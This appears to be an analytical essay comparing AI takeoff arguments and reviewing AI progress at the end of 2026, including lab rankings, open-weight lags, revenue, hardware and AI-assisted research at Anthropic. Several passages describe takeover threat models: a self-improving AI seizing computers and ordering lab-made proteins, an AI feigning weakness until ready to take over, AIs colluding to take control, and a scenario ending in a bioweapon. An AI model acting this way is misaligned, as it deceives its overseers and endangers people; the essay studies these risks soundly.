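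Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and computers and copy nothing from each other. Above the threshold, the laboratory with better AI improves at a higher percentage rate, so the ratio between them grows, while below it that laboratory improves at a lower rate and the ratio shrinks. Being above the threshold is not enough to make *λx* positive, because the leader must also gain more from its AI than the follower gains by copying.

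The 9% estimate therefore suggests that *λx* has been negative on average since early 2025, unlike in most of RAND's runs. A better estimate would come from experiments that give some researchers a newer model and others an older one. Laboratories could also publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

Even above the threshold, AI might improve quickly at writing algorithms and slowly at other work. The leader would then pull ahead on tests of AI research without gaining nearly as much income.

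### Measuring the technology gap

Whether a technology gap seems to close or widen can depend on how it is measured. Suppose one AI answers 99% of questions correctly and another answers 90%. Later, the first answers 99.999% correctly and the second 99.9%. The difference between their scores has fallen from 9 percentage points to about 0.1, but the weaker AI has gone from making ten times as many mistakes as the stronger one to making a hundred times as many.

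Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets would eventually build models close to the best. They measured performance by how well an AI predicts the next word in a text, and extra computing power improves this less and less.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a later paper by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), showed that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. It compared a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap always closes in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If the measure has no limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow. The length of task an AI can complete grows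 faster than that, so the gap remains on this measure.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what people value. For a company that needs an AI to sort its post, a 99.9% success rate may be nearly as good as 99.999%. But if a project has ten thousand steps and a single mistake would ruin it, an AI with a 99.9% success rate per step would almost never finish it.

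An overall score can also hide differences between developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of convergence: "crowding", where developers have similar overall performance, and "monoculture", where they have similar strengths and weaknesses. Two developers might have the same average score even though only one is good at the work that matters most for further progress.

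### Measuring deployment and hardware

A gap in technology can close while gaps in infrastructure and adoption stay open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. RAND points out that such efficiency gains do not give a country more data centres or get its businesses to use AI more widely.

The table lists how RAND set the values for deployment and hardware and suggests what researchers could measure instead.

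| Parameter | How RAND set its range | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| *λz*, catching up in deployment | Smartphone ownership, which took four years to rise from 10% to 50% | The share of work that uses AI in each country, year by year |
| *λh*, catching up in hardware | Building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres | Each country's working AI chips |
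| *μ*, from income to hardware | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of national income | How much this spending rises when income rises |
| *ρ*, from technology to deployment | No earlier evidence, so 0 to 1 | How much use grows after a better model comes out |
| *β*, from deployment to technology | No earlier evidence, so 0 to 1 | How much better a model becomes when its developer trains it on data from users |

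The hardware values are probably the easiest to estimate, because chips and data centres are expensive and hard to hide. But *μ* may be a poor guide to what AI companies can spend. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors currently provide most of the money, so a company with little income can still build a lot of hardware if investors expect it to succeed.

*β* may be the hardest to estimate, although it appears in the test for both ample and scarce hardware. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with data from its users and one without, and compare them. This comparison would miss other things a company learns from wide use, such as which products customers want.

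## Restating the main takeoff arguments in common terms

RAND's test needs numbers that people who argue about AI takeoff seldom give. We can still compare their arguments by asking who wins, what the winner gets, how long it takes, where AI falls on the scale, which property puts it there, and what observation would count against the argument. We first need to separate speed, continuity and locality, which people often treat as one thing.

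### Speed, continuity and locality

Speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Continuity is whether it gets there through many small steps or a few large ones. Locality is whether one party gets there while the others remain far behind.

A takeoff can be fast and still global. If AI made the world economy double every month, but every new method reached every country within three days, the leader would be only about 7% ahead. A takeoff can also be slow and local. Our ancestors took about seven million years to pull away from chimpanzees, who gained nothing from it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that improvements in human genes could not spread to chimpanzees.

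Sudden progress doesn't have to be local either. If a university publishes a method that makes every AI ten times as capable overnight, nobody gets ahead. In Bostrom's accelerating model, progress is smooth, yet the leader ends up about forty times as capable as a follower one month behind.

Whether progress looks smooth depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

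The word "slow" can also mislead, because a takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense would still bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, almost seven times the present rate.

### Yudkowsky: an AI that redesigns itself

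People have greatly improved their technology without using it to build much better brains. Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would use each improvement to help make the next. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to explode. He thought anything in between was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

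A simple equation helps to show how narrow the keyhole is. Let *y* be the AI's capability, which starts at 1, *m* its initial growth rate, and *p* the strength of the feedback:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y^{\,p}$$

When *p* is 1, the AI's capability grows at a constant percentage rate. The rate falls over time when *p* is below 1 and rises when *p* is above 1. The table shows how long the AI takes to become a thousand times as capable if *m* is 1 per year.

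| Feedback *p* | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years |
| 1 | 7 years |
| 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years |

Perfectly steady growth requires one exact value, but any value between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a takeoff of five to ten years. The range of values that gives a takeoff people could follow is therefore wider than Yudkowsky's keyhole comparison implies. The result also depends on *m*, since every time in the table is a hundred times shorter if *m* is 100 per year. One reader of the post objected that *m* could take any value and asked why nobody was trying to estimate it.

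In the comments, Yudkowsky defended the keyhole argument by saying that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, just as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. Another reader replied that people would do all the early work on an AI, so its progress would start at a human pace. This seems a good objection, because the temperature comparison works only if the starting speed could be almost anything.

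In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the argument with an analogy from nuclear physics. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the by-products of earlier fissions. With the same *k* but no late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

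Yudkowsky described three possible results for AI. If *k* is below 1, the improvements run out and AI barely changes the world. If *k* is slightly above 1, the whole economy speeds up together, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If *k* is well above 1 and the AI does not have to wait for slow steps such as building a chip factory, its abilities grow explosively. It rewrites its software, buys or steals more computers, and learns to design proteins. It then emails the designs to laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the products to build molecular factories.

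Yudkowsky's main evidence is that evolution did not need longer and longer to produce each large gain in human ancestors' intelligence. Christiano's reply is probably the best one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company whose sales leap when it sets up a sales department, but only because it had forgotten to do so for years. AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should miss fewer such gains. Yudkowsky accepted that this could change the shape of the progress curve, but he did not think it showed that an AI with most of the ability would come well before one with all of it.

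He expected a single winner mostly because he expected very large returns. If the leader's ability rises sharply, a rival that was seven days behind is far too weak to stop the leader from shutting it down. In the extreme case, a project finds a trick that produces superintelligence in five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, and the project has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars.

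Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and this made him take a takeoff among many AIs more seriously. His later writing is less about who gets ahead. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) discusses his May 2026 post on the "irretrievability" of developing superintelligence.

His position is hard to test early because he expects ordinary trends to continue until shortly before the explosion. The best evidence against it would be several years in which AIs did most AI research while a number of rivals stayed close together.

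### Hanson: many small improvements

In a later restatement of his argument, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote that growth is steady because innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. If each innovation adds 0.01% to output, the world needs about 7,000 of them to double its output, and a company that makes 70 and keeps them secret gets less than 1% ahead.

Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern because he thought a mind's abilities depend mostly on how much it knows. In "I Heart Cyc", a post in Yudkowsky and Hanson, he defended a project that had spent decades entering everyday facts into a computer by hand. If knowledge matters more than design, a team with a clever new design still lacks most of what it needs. Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. They need enormous amounts of text, as Hanson's view suggests, but one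 general method learns from all of it without anyone entering facts by hand.

Hanson also expected developers to sell their improvements. An AI developer with a useful method may earn far more by selling it widely than by keeping it private, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book than by keeping it at home. He expected the transition to much faster growth to take about ten years. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) shows that he still doubted a hard takeoff eight years after the debate.

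Yudkowsky replied by asking why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country isn't getting further ahead. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote in 2013, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because it means small steps are not enough to keep competitors close in productivity. If the company in the example made all 7,000 innovations and none leaked, it would be twice as productive as its rivals without making a large discovery.

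Hanson's position would be hard to defend if one project kept a large and growing lead through methods that its rivals could neither buy nor copy. A single discovery worth a noticeable fraction of the world economy would also be evidence against it.

### Christiano: a weaker version comes first

Christiano's argument for continuity depends on investment. If people can build something very useful, they can usually build a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version is still worth a lot of money. When many companies are looking for that money, someone will build the worse version first. So before any AI is excellent at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it.

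Yudkowsky objected that small differences in a feedback loop can have enormous effects, and compared a pile with a *k* of 0.999 to one with a *k* of 1.001. After 100 generations, the first has about 10% fewer neutrons than it started with and the second has about 10% more. After 10,000 generations, the first has less than a ten-thousandth of its original neutrons and the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. The difference seems more sudden when generations are shorter. A pile goes through 10,000 generations very quickly, but a company that releases a new AI every six months needs fifty years to go through 100.

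*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* doubts that the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction works. Neutrons disappear, but an AI keeps the improvements it has already made, so there may be no sharp threshold between failing and exploding. The essay also rejects the idea that AI must do all of AI research or none of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for the hardest problems.

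Yudkowsky had other reasons to think that the weaker versions might not show up in economic figures. Regulators can keep an imperfect product off the market for years. An AI planning to take over might pretend to be less capable until it is ready. Either would make a smooth improvement in ability look sudden from outside.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which Yudkowsky thought more likely. AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how abruptly AI can improve. But the two companies reached that score within days of each other, as one would expect if Hanson were right about locality.

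Christiano's recent statements show why his 2018 argument shouldn't be taken as reassurance, as it sometimes is. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AIs would make the decisions humans make now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen opposing the US military. He would put the chance at about one in two if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

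He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He says his clearest mistake was expecting AI to improve much more slowly than it has.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output doubles during 2028. At normal growth rates, output would have risen by only about 12% over the previous four years, so it would not have doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Christiano could still be right if factories and governments took several years to make use of superintelligence. He also always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance, about one in three when he debated Yudkowsky.

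### AI 2027: a few months become decisive

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company uses its AIs to do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. By the autumn of 2027, research is going about fifty times as fast as it would with people alone. A Chinese rival, which has stolen one of the company's earlier models, is about two months behind.

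At that speed, two months equal about eight years of ordinary progress. The two months are the fixed lag in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, and AI research is what accelerates. The scenario also meets the condition in his corrected version of the argument, because the leader's own AIs now make most of the discoveries the leader uses.

*Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) summarises the two endings. In one, the AI does not share its makers' goals and kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, a committee from the company and the US government controls the AI, and might use the AI's loyalty to stay in power. The winner is an AI in the first ending and a few people in the second, so neither is an ordinary win for a company or a country.

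Kokotajlo now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, according to *AI #194*. His group tracks progress towards an intelligence explosion using two milestones, which Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The first is an AI that can take over AI research, and the second is an AI that could do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second, but he sees a less than 50% chance of reaching even the first in 2027.

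Kokotajlo does not think this outcome is inevitable. *AI 2040*, a 2026 follow-up he co-wrote, proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research. He discussed the proposal on a Lawfare podcast.

Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence may come soon but finds the economics of *AI 2040* absurd. He objects to its figures, which *FP! Week In Review #41* gives as growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% a year until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. This is a reasonable objection about how quickly anyone can build factories and reorganise companies. It weakens *AI 2027* less, because there the winner needs control of the best AI, which it could gain before most of the economy changes.

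A stronger objection is that research may speed up much less than the scenario assumes. AIs that write code a hundred times faster still have to wait for experiments to finish, and every laboratory has a limited number of chips. If AIs did nearly all of the research at a leading company and the pace of progress only doubled, a two-month lead would equal four months of ordinary progress, which a rival might easily make up.

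### Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in "AI as Normal Technology", also published in April 2025. They separate three processes: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products. Each has its own speed, and the last is the slowest. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly.

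They expect the large economic effects to take decades. By then, many companies would have learned to use AI, and the gains would have spread across whole industries, as those of electricity did. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that even a very capable AI can affect the world only as far as people let it use money and machines and make decisions. They expect supervising AIs to become a growing share of human work.

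"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions make its position easier to test. If AI became far better at persuasion, it might get the access it needed without anyone carefully deciding to grant it. The position would also be weaker if hospitals, banks and governments handed their most important decisions to AI within a few years.

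The most direct reply is Yudkowsky's argument about regulation. He has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the car, but AI could cause a disaster without their approval. Another reply is that AI companies adopt their own products almost at once. In *AI 2027*, the decisive use of AI is inside one company, which doesn't have to wait for anyone to redesign a factory.

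Many people now hold views between these two. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who are not very worried about AI often expect it to match humans soon but to transform the physical world very slowly. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, for example, says in an interview in *FP! Week In Review #41* that the best AI is improving extremely fast but companies will take a while to reorganise around it.

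Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint article with some of the people who wrote the scenario, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" (November 2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of general AI, and that AI would not be a normal technology if that happened soon. So they disagree less about what such an AI could do than about whether anyone will have one in the next few years.

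### The answers side by side

| Position | Winner | Prize | Period | Place on the scale | Property responsible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The first AI to keep improving itself | The option of ruling | Hours to a few years | Far end | Strong feedback with few slow steps | AIs do most AI research for years and rivals stay close |
| Hanson | No single party | Income | About ten years, then doublings every few months | Near industry, or more ordinary | Many small innovations that people sell and copy | One project keeps a growing lead that rivals cannot buy or copy |
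| Christiano | No single laboratory, but perhaps AIs as a group | Income, then control | Years of visible acceleration; takeover possible within three years | Middle for laboratories, far end if AIs take control | Investors pay for every intermediate step | Output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it |
| *AI 2027* | An AI or a small committee | Control of the world | A year or two | Far end | Automated research speeds up while the lag stays fixed | Automated research brings only a small speed-up |
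| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many firms and their customers | Income | Decades | Ordinary end | Slow adoption and human control over access | Institutions quickly hand over important decisions |

### Where the positions conflict

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the size of the steps. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job, which supports Christiano's view, but the example of nuclear weapons supports Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky argues that the measures that improve smoothly do not predict when an AI will be able to do something new and important, such as inventing a weapon. In reply, Christiano offered to predict gradual progress on other measures too, including how much people pay for AI and how many jobs it does. They disagree most clearly about how long AI will do a large part of AI research while still needing people. Christiano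 expects this period to last long enough for everyone to notice, while Yudkowsky suggested that it might last a month, or even an hour.

Hanson and Christiano both expect small steps, but Hanson's argument also requires the steps to come from many different places. If a single company took a thousand small steps in a row, Christiano's argument would still hold but Hanson's would not.

*AI 2027* disagrees with Hanson about leaks. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated whether secrets would still get out once AIs did the research, but they mostly discussed knowledge that spreads through people and products. Stealing the AI itself is different, because a thief who copies the file gets years of work at once. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* argues that nobody could protect a model from a determined government while it was running in commercial data centres around the world.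 A model that a company keeps for its own use might be easier to guard.

Stealing the leader's AI may close the gap only briefly. If the thief can run as many copies as the leader, the two can improve their AIs at the same speed. If it has only a tenth of the leader's chips, it catches up at first and then starts to fall behind again. Theft therefore makes computing power more important and research secrets less so. One could test which side is right about leaks in general by tracking how many months followers trail the leader as AIs do more of the research. Hanson's argument requires that lag to shrink about as fast as progress speeds up, while *AI 2027* requires it to stay roughly the same.

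Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much an AI would depend on outside suppliers. In terms of Fermi's pile, they disagree about how much of the feedback is delayed. An AI that can improve a great deal through software alone doesn't have to wait for suppliers. But an AI that soon needs better chips, new materials or robots has to trade with the companies that make them, and those companies get some of the gains.

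Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, chips and robotics. Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year. If the answer is 2, a one-year lead in AI is worth two years of industrial progress. If it is 50, the same lead is worth fifty years, more than the thirty that Kokotajlo thought could once have let a great power conquer the world.

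### Different winners and different prizes

Some of the remaining disagreement is only apparent. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss income, and *AI 2027* is about control. One company could gain the option of ruling in the second year even if hospitals took thirty years to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor contradict the scenario only with their further claim that nobody can turn a capable AI into power without first getting many other people to use it or give it access.

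Hanson compares AI projects with one another. If a thousand projects advance together, the spread between them is small and he counts the takeoff as global. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen but pointed out that humans might not advance with them. AIs can copy improvements from one another, but nobody can install those improvements in a human brain. He compared humans in such a world to a country whose laws keep out foreign investment, so it stays poor while other countries get rich. A takeoff could therefore be shared among as many AI projects as Hanson expects and still leave most people with very little.

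Christiano's recent warnings raise the same problem. Suppose three companies have equally good AIs, and the AIs work together to take control. The technology looks ordinary if we compare the companies, since none of them has won, but it is at the winner-take-all end of the scale if we compare humans with AIs. The spread of our own species likewise looks extreme when we compare species and unremarkable when we compare bands of hunters. Slowing down the leading company might prevent a local takeoff by its AI, but it would do little to stop a joint takeover.

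## Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been trading first place in AI every few weeks. All three are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. AI systems still depend on the people who run them, but their help has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. A firm, a country and an AI system should therefore each be placed separately on the scale.

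### The leading laboratories

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. It introduced the current version on 27 October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google took first place the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 against Carbon's 60, according to iXBT's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026).

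OpenAI moved into second place on the Intelligence Index on 17 November with 62 points, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. Google scored 61 the next day with its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's score would have led the index nine days earlier, so judging by released models, the second and third companies are weeks behind the first.

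A company can recover quickly, as Google did in 2026. In August SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote that Google's odds of having the best model again had fallen to zero. In early September Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the index. Google's next large model matched OpenAI's best at the end of that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and four weeks later Google was first.

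This is what one would expect from an ordinary technology, in which leads are short and rivals catch up. But the new model also scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model, released about seven months earlier. A company that can gain that much with one model could also pull away from its rivals. And Google has its own chips and data centres and a very profitable search business, so a smaller company that fell to tenth place might have stayed there.

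The order also depends on the test. When the current index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of its nine tests and five other models led the remaining six. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a different set of tasks but found it weak at software engineering. On Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Google held the top three places there in the week of 16 to 22 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Arena's scores imply that people would prefer the first model's answer to the seventh's only about 53% of the time.

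If each company is best at something, customers have reason to buy from several of them. But a company could be ahead in AI research without leading the general rankings, and AI research may matter most for a lasting lead.

### Two refutations in one month

OpenAI and Anthropic also both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This was a famous conjecture from around 2000 that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released an AI-made refutation on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own, and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

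For this problem, at least, neither company had an ability the other lacked, and their findings became public almost at once. That fits Hanson's view of how innovation works.

But the two results are a poor measure of the gap between the companies. If a problem requires a capability of 50, an AI at 60 and an AI at 600 will both solve it. The dates also depend on when each company decided to try the problem and when it chose to publish, so we cannot tell from them whether OpenAI had its proof before or after 16 October. A ten-day lag would be trivial at today's pace, but in a fast takeoff where capability doubled every week, the leader would be about 2.7 times as capable as the follower.

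### Open-weight models and China

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and people often use how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models as an estimate of China's lag. The two lags can differ because Amazon and the French company Mistral also publish weights, while Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

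Open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI. For cyber skills, the same source lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

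The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares all models on one fixed index so that changes in the test do not distort the result. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that open-weight models have mostly come out two to six months after a closed model with the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. It was still the best on 3 December, but by then it was 93 days behind.

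| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

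The lag may be longer on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Similarly, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3 points on the old version of the Intelligence Index but by 12 on the new version, which relies more on private questions and answers. Developers may be training their models on public tests, or on tasks very like them, which would make the models look better than they are.

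China's position got worse in the autumn. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months, up from three to six. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases as a result. At that point, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

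Some users would hardly notice such a difference. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Going by Arena's November scores, people would prefer the best Chinese model's answer to the best American model's about 44% of the time.

A lag of three to nine months is very short compared with the four decades countries have taken on average to adopt a new technology. It is also at the short end of Bostrom's range for the races between the United States and the Soviet Union, where the follower was one month to five years behind. Anyone who argues that one country will win therefore has to show that a lead of a few months is about to matter much more than it used to.

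### Revenue, prices and users

AI developers' revenue has been growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

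If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times larger in three years. Investors don't seem to expect this. iXBT reported in November that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in its share sale. That is less than half a percent of the $400 trillion that Forethought estimated the world's machines and buildings are worth.

Users' gains are harder to estimate. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and calculated that it was worth about $97 billion to them in 2024. The main developers' revenue from it that year was about $7 billion. Several of them were losing money, but even if all of that revenue had been profit, their captured share would have been about 7%, which looks much like Nordhaus's figure for ordinary innovations. However, the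 estimate leaves out businesses, and revenue has grown many times over since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2026.

Competition is pushing down the price of any given level of ability. OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol scored as well as OpenAI's previous best model at about 15% of the cost per task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Gemini 4 Carbon three weeks after Carbon came out, for less than half the standard price. In the summer, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a DeepSeek model that cost about three cents per task on an earlier version of the index, a tenth of what other models with similar scores cost.

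Because prices fall, most of the benefit of last year's AI goes to its users, but developers can charge far more for the newest AI. Among the ten highest-scoring models in late October, the cheapest cost $0.96 per task and the most expensive $13.04. If a slightly better model helps customers win a lawsuit or find a drug first, they may pay thirteen times as much for it, and most of the profit could go to the developer with the best model that month. That would make the market winner-take-all in Frank and Cook's sense, although the winner might change several times a year.

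AI has also reached people unusually quickly. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Google said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But Comin and Mestieri found that older technologies often arrived everywhere and poor countries still used them far less than rich ones. User counts don't measure how much people use AI, since a student who asks a free chatbot one question a week and a company that runs ten thousand AI agents all night both count as users.

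### Chips and data centres

Hardware is much more concentrated than the ability to build a good model. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that computing power.

Moggi argues that this concentration comes from the technology itself. Developers have improved AI mostly by using more data and computing power, so the companies that can afford the most hardware get the best results and attract more money to buy hardware. On this view, new competitors won't necessarily break up the concentration in AI the way they did with Newcomen's and Watt's engines.

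RAND describes a hardware moat, in which a leader keeps spending its extra income on more data centres. This could let one country end up with most of the income from AI even if the technology spreads fairly freely. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro's availability to everyone is weak evidence about who will get most of that income. RAND adds that China could also build such a moat, because it is good at building infrastructure and putting technology to use on a large scale.

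The American restrictions on chips show how much a government can do with a lead in hardware. They left some data centres in Asia with spare capacity while Chinese developers had too little. But they also give China a strong reason to stop depending on American chips, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If Huawei's chips become good enough, the restrictions will have shortened the American lead in the long run.

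### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

The best evidence about feedback comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff, and published their assessment on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It also reports that on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this speedup by increasing its training computation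 faster than before.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen only about 20% without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

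The doubling could be an overestimate, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. It could also be the start of a larger increase. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, although its researchers changed their minds about this several times and are not confident. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

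The finding supports one claim made by Yudkowsky and *AI 2027*, that AI can noticeably speed up work on better AI. Mowshowitz considers the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. But the finding doesn't show that a leader's advantage reinforces itself, because OpenAI and Google also use their own models for research, and nobody has published a similar assessment of either company. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, Anthropic led every other company by almost five points in June and by three points in November. The index changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Anthropic's lead in released models is growing.

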